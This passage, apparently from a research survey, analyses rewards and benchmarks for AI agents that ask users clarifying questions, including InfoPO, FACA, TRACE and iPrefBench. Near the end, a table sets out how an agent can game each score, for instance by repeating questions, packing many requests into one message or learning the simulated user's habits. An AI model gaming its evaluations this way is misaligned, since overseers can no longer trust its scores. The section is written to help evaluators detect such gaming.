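The main experiment trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions about financial tables, with GPT-4o as the simulated user. One question was about a company's operating loss carryforward but didn't specify the year. A model without this training asked for "more context", and after the simulated user reworded the same request, it answered 131,028. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the right figure, 73,260.

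Before reinforcement learning, the model had an average overlap of 0.581 and never asked anything. The table shows results on 1,952 test questions after training with parts of the reward removed.

| Training reward | Overlap, all questions | Overlap where the model asked | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the bonus | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
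| Without credit for replies | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Final answer only | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bonus clearly makes the model ask. Credit for replies adds about 0.05 to the overall overlap, with or without the bonus, and the researchers conclude that this credit teaches the model how to ask. The third column is weak support for that conclusion, because only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test questions have the same share, about 61% of those on which the fully trained model asked for clarification were already clear, and even a well-chosen clarifying question could not have uncovered anything there.

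Each row also comes from a single training run. Changing the bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5 lowered the overlap by 0.09, more than removing the credit for replies did, so a difference of 0.05 could partly be luck. The evidence from the smaller 3B model is stronger. Without credit for replies, that model asked questions about as often, but its overlap after asking fell to nearly zero.

The reference model has to stay fixed. When the researchers let the model in training score its own questions, overlap fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23.3% of the ambiguous requests. An evaluator who compares agents also needs a fixed reference model, because credits from two different models aren't on the same scale.

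The credit also depends on the user as much as on the question. With a 3B model as the simulated user, overlap after asking dropped from 0.768 to 0.536. Only one of the eight replies the researchers checked matched what the user was supposed to want. When asked which expense was meant, the model named research and development instead of selling and administration, so a good question would have received poor credit.

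### Measuring the change in the next action

Many tasks have no single correct answer whose probability a model could compute. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, measure instead how far a reply changes what the agent does next. They take the next action as the agent actually wrote it and compute its probability twice, once with the reply $o_t$ and once with the text "No information found." in its place, written $\varnothing$. If the action consists of $L$ tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time, the reward is

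$$r_t=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big[\ln\pi(y_k\mid h_t,o_t,y_{<k})-\ln\pi(y_k\mid h_t,\varnothing,y_{<k})\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent itself, $h_t$ is the history up to and including the question, but not the reply, and $y_{<k}$ are the tokens of the action before $y_k$.

Suppose the agent learns that the user wants the fiscal quarter and immediately chooses the fiscal table, which it would otherwise have chosen half the time. If that choice takes one token, the reward is again $\ln 2$. If the choice is one token in a 20-token database query, and the other 19 are as likely with the answer as without it, the reward is 0.035. The same answer can therefore produce a reward one-twentieth as large simply because the next action is longer.

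Kong and colleagues support the reward with two theorems. One states that its expected value equals a *conditional mutual information*, the amount that the reply $O_t$ reveals about the next action $A_{t+1}$ once the history $H_t$ is known:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t]=I(O_t;A_{t+1}\mid H_t)$$

The proof covers a slightly different reward. That reward isn't divided by the length of the action, and it compares the agent's behavior after the actual reply with its average behavior over all the replies the user might have given. An agent that reads the placeholder "No information found." may do something else, such as ask again. If it would then choose the fiscal table only one time in ten, the reward is $\ln 10$, or 2.3, instead of 0.69. Kong and colleagues tried four placeholders and got similar averages, between 0.193 and 0.220, but none of the four reproduces the average over possible replies.

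The other theorem is meant to show that an agent can't succeed without earning this reward. If the user has one of $M$ equally likely intents and the agent succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta$, it claims that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\ \ge\ \ln M-h(\delta)-\delta\ln(M-1)$$

where $h(\delta)=-\delta\ln\delta-(1-\delta)\ln(1-\delta)$. The quarterly report has four intents, so an agent that always succeeds should collect at least $\ln 4$, or 1.39.

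An agent that asks about the quarter, then about revenue, and then writes the report is a counterexample to the theorem. It would ask about revenue whatever the first reply was, so the question about the quarter earns 0. The revenue question earns 0.69. The agent always succeeds, but its total reward is half of what the theorem requires. The error is in a step of the proof that ignores how an action depends on earlier replies. The bound would hold if it counted each action's dependence on all the replies so far. As a score for single questions, the published reward gives no credit for an answer that the agent uses only after its next action.

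Kong and colleagues don't train on this reward alone. They run the agent five times on each request and compute how far each run's final result, and each turn's information reward, lies above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. They combine the two as

$$A=A_{\text{result}}+\beta\,g\,A_{\text{info}},\qquad g=\frac{1}{1+e^{s/\kappa}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the five final results, and $\beta$ and $\kappa$ are constants. If all five runs end the same way, the results can't show which run was better, and $g$ takes its highest value, 0.5. It falls as the results spread out. With the constants for UserGym, a set of eight interactive tasks, the information reward has a weight of 0.25 when all five runs fail and about 0.14 when two succeed. On τ²-Bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, the weight drops from 0.05 to practically nothing. Groups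 with identical results were common early in training, at 38% on UserGym and 76% on τ²-Bench for Qwen2.5 7B.

On a programming benchmark where a simulated user has the missing details, Qwen2.5 7B trained with this method passed all the hidden tests on 42.6% of tasks, compared with 35.2% for the best competing training method. The model's average score over all the benchmarks was 0.455, against 0.410. That average is only a rough guide, because it mixes success rates with a score that can exceed 1.

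Training on the information reward without the final result raised the average from 0.267 to 0.312. For Qwen3 4B, it lowered the average slightly, from 0.326 to 0.319. Teaching an agent to seek replies that change its behavior evidently isn't enough to make it finish the task.

Kong and colleagues also examined which turns earn the reward. On τ²-Bench, turns they classed as good averaged 0.380 and meaningless ones 0.017. A turn counted as good if it was a valid tool call or a message that didn't repeat earlier content, so this test shows only that the reward can detect useless turns, not that it can rank useful ones. In another test, questions about a specific missing detail, such as an order number, averaged 0.359, while general ones like "Could you tell me more?" averaged 0.203. But in an agent trained without the factor $g$, general questions averaged more (0.272 against 0.241). The reward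 formula uses the agent's own probabilities, so the same kind of question can rank high for one agent and low for another.

### Reactions, remaining gaps and beliefs

*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses no probabilities. Its method, FACA, scores everything the agent did between two user messages by how the user reacts. The reaction counts as +1 if the user confirms, closes the conversation or supplies something the agent asked for, 0 if the reply is vague, and −1 if the user asks for clarification, objects or changes their mind. FACA then compares this score with the reactions at the same turn in other runs on the same request and adds half of the standardized difference to the credit for the final result. Over three training runs, average success on nine customer-service test sets rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8B model and from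 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14B model. Most of the gain came from telephone support, where users try a step on their own phone and report whether it worked. A reply to a clarifying question is less informative. A specific question about page layout gets the same +1 as one about the quarter if the user answers it, and if every run gets that reaction at that turn, the reaction adds no credit. The labels also come from the simulated user, which records them privately with each message, so an evaluator would have to infer them for real users.

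*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) scores the tool calls of agents that search for documents, but its formula would also work for users' replies. Each step is scored by how much of the remaining gap to the correct answer it closes. If $\bar\ell_k$ is the average log-probability per token that a fixed model assigns to the correct answer after step $k$, the gap is $d_k=-\bar\ell_k+0.1$ and the next step's score is $\ln(d_k/d_{k+1})$. For the quarterly report, with a one-token answer, the first question scores 0.63 and the second, whose reply settles the matter, scores 2.07. Adding useless steps doesn't change the total score. On a search benchmark, a 4B model scored 30.0% when trained only on final results, 32.4% with plain differences in log-probability added, and 35.5% with the gap formula. Each figure comes from a single training run.

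In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) reward increases in the agent's own belief in the correct answer. They train small models to play Twenty Questions, in which the agent has up to 20 turns to identify a secret word. After each reply, they compute the probability $b_t$ that the agent gives to the true word, and the turn earns $\max(\ln b_t-\ln b_{t-1},\,0)$, multiplied by a small weight. A reply that lowers this probability therefore earns zero rather than a negative reward. The probability comes from the model being trained, whereas CIGAsk uses a fixed model. A 4B model trained this way identified 33.7% of the test words, compared with 24.4% for one trained with a single score for each whole game.

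### What the estimates leave out

In the simpler version of the report, the user has specified net revenue and only the quarter is unclear. For this version, the table compares one question's effect on the final utility with the credit it earns from CIGAsk's formula, before the factor of 0.3, and from InfoPO's formula. The values are for a hypothetical agent that uses each reply immediately in a one-token action and would choose each option half the time without the reply.

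| Question | Effect on final utility | CIGAsk's credit | InfoPO's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the quarter, before the work starts | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| The same, but a file would have settled it | −0.10 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| The same, after the agent has emailed the report | 0.025 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| About a choice of layout worth 0.02 to the user | −0.09 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| About the quarter, but the user answers wrongly | −0.60 | −0.50 | 0.69 |
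| About the quarter, which the user has already answered | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these questions receive the same credit, although they range from very useful to harmful. If the reference answer for CIGAsk includes the layout, the layout question earns as much as the others, because settling a choice between two equally likely options is worth $\ln 2$ however much or little depends on it. Logarithms also inflate small improvements when success is unlikely. An answer that raises the chance of success from 0.001 to 0.01 earns 2.3, while one that raises it from 0.5 to 1 earns 0.69.

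Neither formula accounts for the user's time. A wasted question scores 0 rather than losing points, and CIGAsk's bonus is the same for one question as for three. An evaluator could subtract 0.1 for each question, but would then have to decide how to weigh that penalty against gains in log-probability. With CIGAsk's factor of 0.3, a reply offsets the penalty if it multiplies the probability of the correct answer by 1.4, whether from 0.01 to 0.014 or from 0.5 to 0.7.

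When the user answers wrongly, CIGAsk's formula gives a negative score. The logarithm of a probability near zero would be a huge penalty, so the method limits the penalty to −0.5. InfoPO, by contrast, rewards a wrong answer as much as a right one, because the agent follows it. The belief-change reward would be 0, and FACA would probably give +1, since the user supplied what the agent asked for.

If the user is normally reliable, however, the wrong reply was bad luck, so an evaluator judging the decision should average the credit over the replies such users might give. For CIGAsk, the evaluator can generate several replies and run the reference model on each one, which takes much less compute than completing the run.

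Another weakness of the log-probability is that it measures whether the conversation contains the answer but not whether the agent can still use it. In the emailed report example, the reference model can predict the right report perfectly after the user's reply, but the agent can no longer deliver it before people have read the wrong one. This is why the experiments that supplied answers at set times had to let the agents continue to the end. Forced rollouts also capture this loss, as long as the evaluator restores the sent email along with the rest of the state and includes the harm it did in $R$.

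### Training gains and accurate scores

A signal can train better agents even if it doesn't score questions correctly. All these methods also train on the final result, which can correct some errors in the credit for single turns. A rough signal can also help when every run in a group fails, because the agent then can't learn anything from the final results.

Auzina and colleagues found that training with the belief-change reward went best when they ignored drops in belief, but this rule makes the reward inaccurate as a score. If one reply halves the probability of the right word and the next restores it, the agent is back where it started but has received a reward of 0.69.

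TRACE similarly replaces each step's credit with a weighted average of its own and those of the next two steps, because a search may only turn up a link to a page where the agent then finds the evidence. Versions with moderate look-ahead scored 34.7% and 35.6% on the search benchmark, compared with 30.0% without credit for steps. Suppose an agent asks about the quarter, asks about it again and then asks about revenue. With TRACE's weights, these questions receive credits of 0.80, 0.92 and 2.07, leaving out the share of the final result that the method gives to the last few steps. The repeated question receives more credit than the original because it comes just before the useful question about revenue.

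FACA's control experiments show more directly that the content of a signal matters for training. In a single run with the 8B model, average success was 34.7% with final results alone and 39.4% with FACA. It was 33.9% when Zhao and colleagues shifted every reaction by one user message, and 32.7% when they assigned +1 and −1 at random. The gain therefore seems to depend on matching each reaction to the right part of the run. This supports the signal as a whole, over thousands of turns, but it could still misjudge many individual questions.

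Auzina and colleagues ran the best test of a signal separately from training. At each turn of Twenty Questions, they had a model propose eight questions, simulated the reply to each, and continued with the question that most raised the model's belief in the secret word. All three models they tested won more games this way than with their ordinary questions. This is good evidence that the signal can pick out useful questions, since nobody had trained the models on it. However, using the true word to select questions could itself give an advantage, because a lucky guess at the word raises belief more than a well-planned question does. The game also suits the signal unusually well, because every question takes one turn, no action is irreversible, and only finding the word matters.

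For an agent that does real work, the evaluator can check credit estimated from completed runs against forced rollouts, without measuring each question's effect precisely. With 1,000 decision points and 20 rollouts per branch, each measured effect has a standard error of about 0.16, which is too large for the measurement to be useful by itself. But if the evaluator sorts the questions by estimated credit into four groups of 250, the average effect in each group has a standard error of about 0.01. If the groups with higher credit don't also have larger effects on the final utility, the estimate isn't measuring the questions' value to the user. The check takes 40,000 rollouts, the same number that would measure 100 questions to within 0.05, and the evaluator has to repeat it when the agent, the kind of task or the simulated user changes substantially.

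## Choosing, combining and reporting the scores

The quarterly report example shows how much the scores can differ for the same agents. Suppose five agents write the report when both the quarter and the kind of revenue are unclear. The first never asks, the second asks only about the quarter, the third asks both questions at the start, and the fourth does the same but then repeats them. The fifth, the late asker, builds the report on guesses, asks both questions near the end, and recovers 60% of the loss from guessing.

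| Agent | Ask-F1 | Value of the result | Questions | Score at 0.1 per question | Score at 0.3 per question | Price at which it ties with never asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – |
| Asks one question | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Asks both at the start | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.375 |
| Asks both twice | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.1875 |
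| Asks both late | 1 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.225 |

For the first four agents, the value of the result is the chance of a correct report. Full information is worth 0.75 more than guessing, so the late asker's result is worth $0.25+0.6\times0.75=0.7$. The last column gives each agent's break-even penalty per question, which is its extra value over the silent agent divided by its number of questions. The silent agent resolves no gap, so its Ask-F1 is 0. The last three agents all get 1 because the formula doesn't account for repetition or timing.

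Raising the penalty per question from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers an agent's score by 0.2 for each question it asks. The agent that asks everything twice loses 0.8 and drops from second place to last. It falls behind the late asker at a penalty of 0.15, the one-question agent at 0.167 and the silent agent at 0.1875. The late asker falls behind the one-question agent at 0.2, because its second question adds only 0.2 to the result. The silent agent loses nothing and rises from last place to second. Above 0.375, it also overtakes the agent that asks both questions at the start and becomes the best of the five, although its Ask-F1 is still 0.

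*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines precision so that repetition lowers it, counting only the first request for each missing fact as useful. The agent that asks both questions twice then has a precision of 0.5. The harmonic mean of its precision and recall is 0.67, the same as for the agent that asks one question, although a user would prefer the repetitive agent at a penalty of 0.1 per question and the one-question agent at 0.3. The agent that asks late still has a harmonic mean of 1.

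### Matching the score to the purpose

To find out why an agent fails, an evaluator needs more than its result. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FDE-Bench*, test agents on 49 cases from real customer projects. In one, a warehouse wants each stack to hold "one product type" but doesn't mention that two batches of the same product count as different types. A score of 1 means that the agent's solution is as good as the one the customer accepted, and breaking a firm business rule scores 0. On 20 cases, they compared three conditions. Here are the results for one model, Kimi K3, in two harnesses:

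| Harness | Request only | Simulated customer answers questions | Complete information |
|---|---|---|---|
| opencode | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| kimi | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

The two systems score the same when they can ask a customer questions. Complete information raises the score by only 0.08 in opencode, compared with 0.35 in the other harness, so most of opencode's shortfall comes from doing the work badly. Ask-F1 wouldn't have shown this difference, since the two systems' questions covered 55% and 56% of the missing requirements over all 49 cases. Part of the difference may be chance, because the comparison uses only twenty cases.

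The evaluator can then look at single decisions to see where the agent lost the information. In a case about restocking shops, GPT-6 Astra asked whether it had to use stock in the same city before buying from suppliers. It still planned to buy an item from a supplier when the local warehouse held 327 units, and the run scored 0.

The whole-trajectory score is the right one for choosing an agent to use, with the penalty for each question set by how much the user minds being asked. iPrefBench has 130 phone tasks with missing details, some of which are in the user's activity history and others known only to the user. Ning and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 look for gaps and ask about them before starting. Its success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%, and its messages to the user rose from 0.24 to 1.37 per task. Precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%, so an evaluator who looked only at precision would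 have rejected the change.

The break-even penalty is $0.146/1.13$, or about 0.13 of a completed task per message. Since one message can ask for several things, the penalty can also be calculated per request. The published recall and precision imply about 48 separate requests before the change and 226 after it, which gives a break-even penalty of about 0.11 per request. If the two sets of runs are independent, the gain in success has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the break-even penalty per message could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.24.

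Training is different because an agent that never succeeds can't learn from its results. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained a small model to control a simulated robot that fetches household objects. A user might ask for "the cup" when there are several. These are the success rates in unfamiliar rooms, by training reward:

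| Reward | Success rate | Questions asked, relative to the minimum needed |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.0% | 0 |
| Intermediate goals | 34.9% | 3.8 |
| Success, intermediate goals and useful questions | 89.8% | 2.6 |

Credit for useful questions made a large difference here. But even the best agent asked 2.6 times as many questions as it needed, although the reward penalized questions over a budget. It makes sense to train on credit for single questions and then use a whole-trajectory score to choose which trained version to keep.

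A score should give credit only for useful questions. *PersonaCUABench* reports that when GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question, its task completion went from 0.582 to 0.549 on 152 combinations of an information task and a simulated user (95% interval for the change: −0.065 to +0.001). Its average number of steps rose from 37 to 50.

### When a good result is no excuse

Some questions should be compulsory. If a company requires its agent to get confirmation before sending the quarterly report to investors, an agent that sends a correct report without confirmation has still broken the rule. The evaluator should score this decision separately and count every omission as a failure.

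A whole-trajectory score is poor at detecting a missing request for confirmation because the omission may rarely cause harm. Suppose an agent never asks for confirmation and sends the wrong report in 1% of its runs. In 100 test runs, there is a 37% chance that it never sends the wrong report, but a check for the confirmation request would fail it in all 100. Even an agent that asks in all of 300 test runs could still skip the question about 1% of the time.

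*DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of this kind, the *Safe Action Rate*. It is the share of tasks involving high-risk tools in which the agent doesn't use such a tool before an effective clarification. Across seven models, since replaced by newer ones, on operating-system and database tasks, the rate was nearly 60% when the user's goal was unclear and about 29% when a value was missing or the request rested on a false assumption. *DRIFT-BENCH* reports this rate, the gain in success from clarifying, and the number of exchanges separately.

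Checking the result can penalize an agent for stopping to confirm something with the user. In one PersonaCUABench task, a user wanted a fixed price before the agent sent an offer to hire someone. The agent stopped to check the price, and the original checker gave it 0 out of 1 because it hadn't sent the offer. The user, who still wanted the hire, rated the run 2 out of 5. Evaluators can avoid much of this conflict by having the simulated user answer the agent's request for confirmation, so that the agent can finish the job.

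### One number or several

There are good reasons to report a single score. Anyone choosing between two agents has to weigh better results against more questions, and a developer who publishes five scores can advertise whichever looks best. The whole-trajectory score already combines the quality of the result with the burden of the questions. Its penalty for each question is easy to interpret as the share of the report's value that the user would give up to avoid that question.

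Other combinations are harder to interpret. Ramrakhya and colleagues' *Ambiguity-Resolution Efficiency Score* is

$$\text{ARS}=\frac{\text{success}}{1+|q_{\text{rel}}-K|+q_{\text{irr}}}$$

where success is 1 or 0, $K$ is the smallest number of questions that settles the matter, $q_{\text{rel}}$ is the number of relevant questions and $q_{\text{irr}}$ the number of irrelevant or redundant ones. Applied to the five agents, with the late asker's 0.7 treated as its chance of success, it gives these averages:

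| Agent | ARS |
|---|---|
| Never asks | 0.08 |
| Asks one question | 0.25 |
| Asks both at the start | 1 |
| Asks both twice | 0.33 |
| Asks both late | 0.70 |

One unnecessary question halves the score of a successful run, while a second takes away only another sixth. Leaving out a necessary question lowers the score as much as asking an unnecessary one. Few users would knowingly choose these weights.

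The formula can also produce odd rankings. When GPT-4o had a complete description of the rooms and some worked examples, it succeeded 96.2% of the time and asked 2.3 times the minimum number of questions. Ramrakhya and colleagues' trained model, which had to explore the rooms, succeeded 89.8% of the time and asked 2.6 times the minimum. Yet the trained model has the higher ARS, 63.2% against 49.7%, possibly because a failed run scores 0 however many questions the agent asked, so questions in failed runs don't lower the score.

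Adding Ask-F1 to the whole-trajectory score is worse, because that score already includes the benefit of good questions. With a penalty of 0.3 per question, the equally weighted average of the two scores is 0.4 for the agent that asks everything twice and 0.125 for the agent that never asks, even though the agent that repeats its questions leaves the user worse off.

Scores for how well an agent asks can't reliably replace a score for its result. Across the 18 systems that Li and colleagues tested, systems whose questions covered more of the missing requirements tended to produce better solutions, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But when the same system repeated the same case, the run with better coverage scored higher in 45% of comparisons and lower in 37%. Precision did not correlate with any measure of delivery.

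An agent can also have good coverage and still get a poor result. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a growing share of the answers on four cases, the average result was 0.059 with none, 0.352 with half and 0.869 with all. The final quarter of the answers accounted for half of the gain.

An average of single-decision scores can hide one skipped confirmation that the lowest score would reveal, so the way the scores are combined matters. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) found in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* that this choice also matters when predicting an agent's success from its confidence at each turn. In an extreme case, confidence on the first turn ranked Qwen3.5-9B's successful runs above its failed ones only 23% of the time, while average confidence over all turns did so 73% of the time.

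The best compromise is to report a single score that combines the task result with the burden on the user, using a stated weight for the burden, alongside precision, recall and the confirmation rate. An agent that breaks a confirmation rule should be disqualified, however high its average score.

### How an agent can exploit each score

An agent can game a score without intending to cheat, because training favors whatever raises the score and developers tend to keep the version that scores best. Each score can be gamed in some way, but the records of the runs usually show how.

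| Score | What raises it without helping the user | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ambiguous requests on which the agent asks | Asking about every request | Questions about complete requests |
| Ask-F1 | Repeating relevant questions, or asking after delivery | Distinct facts learned per question, and the time of each question |
| Result minus a price per message | Packing many requests into one message | Facts requested per message |
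| Success with a simulated user | Learning what that user usually wants | Success without asking that is better than chance |
| At least one success in three runs | Guessing differently each time | A much lower success rate in single runs |
| Gain per question | Asking very rarely | A small total gain |
| Safe Action Rate | Never taking the risky action, or asking about something trivial first | Unfinished tasks, and questions that don't mention the action |
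| Credit for changing the agent's next action | Asking about details of no value | No effect on the final utility in forced rollouts |

An agent that floods the user with questions can still get a high Ask-F1 by repeating useful ones. If it asks about each of the two facts in the quarterly report ten times and adds two useless questions, its precision is $20/22$ and its Ask-F1 is 0.95. The repetition is visible in the number of facts learned per question, which is only $1/11$.

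Evaluators should compare silent guessing with chance. An agent that never asks should get the quarterly report right in about 25 of 100 runs. If it gets 40 right, that is about 3.5 standard errors above chance, so it has probably learned the simulated user's habits. The evaluator can check by redrawing the hidden facts with equal probabilities and repeating the runs.

When the chance of a lucky guess is unknown, reviewers can read the successful runs. *EgoUseBench* did this for 78 successes in 112 runs, recording whether the agent had received an answer before selecting an item, had enough evidence without one, or selected it while at least two plausible items remained. Successes in the last group are lucky guesses. *DSABench* (2026), a test of agents that work with several databases, accounts for luck in its design. The agent decides whether to ask before it learns which of two meanings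 applies, and the evaluator scores both asking and not asking under each meaning. With one question, the agent found exactly the right databases in 58–61% of cases, up from 18–20%.

### What to report

FDE-Bench is a good model for a published evaluation, because it keeps the scores for asking and delivery separate and adds the conditions with no answers and with complete information. A report on an agent's questions should state the following:

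- The decision points, including whether they come from the agent's own runs or from frozen histories, and what the instructions said about asking. In FDE-Bench, the agents had to clarify the request before starting work, and 91% to 99% of the requirements they covered came up in the first exchange. The results therefore reveal little about whether an agent notices a gap halfway through.
- The source of the labels and how well the people or models behind them agree. The engineers who had carried out the original projects marked 266 missing requirements. Five models judged whether the agents' questions covered them, and the panel agreed with two human experts on 93% to 95% of the audited items where the experts were certain.
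- The simulated user, including the model, what it knows and how often it answers correctly. Li and colleagues used GLM-5.3, which saw the complete business information but not the list of requirements. Two experts found 96% and 90% of its audited answers supported by that information. If people take part as well, the evaluator can ask them about the burden. The survey in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* asks whether there were too few or too many questions and how much effort it took to answer them.
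- The price of a question, as a range, with the prices at which the ranking changes. Li and colleagues set no price, so their results don't show which system suits a user with little time. For the five agents above, the scores at 0.1 and 0.3 and the tie at 0.375 would be enough.
- The number of runs per task and how the evaluator combined them. With Kimi K3 in opencode, at least one of three runs produced a valid solution in 92% of cases, but all three did so in only 53%.
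- The uncertainty, calculated over tasks, because repeated runs of one task resemble each other. Bouchard and Chauhan resampled sets of 50 to 200 tasks and found that their intervals typically extended 0.10 either side of the estimate, so they treat their rankings as descriptive only.

FDE-Bench's ranking by success rate shows why that last item is needed. Success rate is the share of runs that match the solution the customer accepted. The top system succeeded in 9 of 147 runs and the runner-up in 8, and across all 18 systems the successes came from only 8 of the 49 cases.
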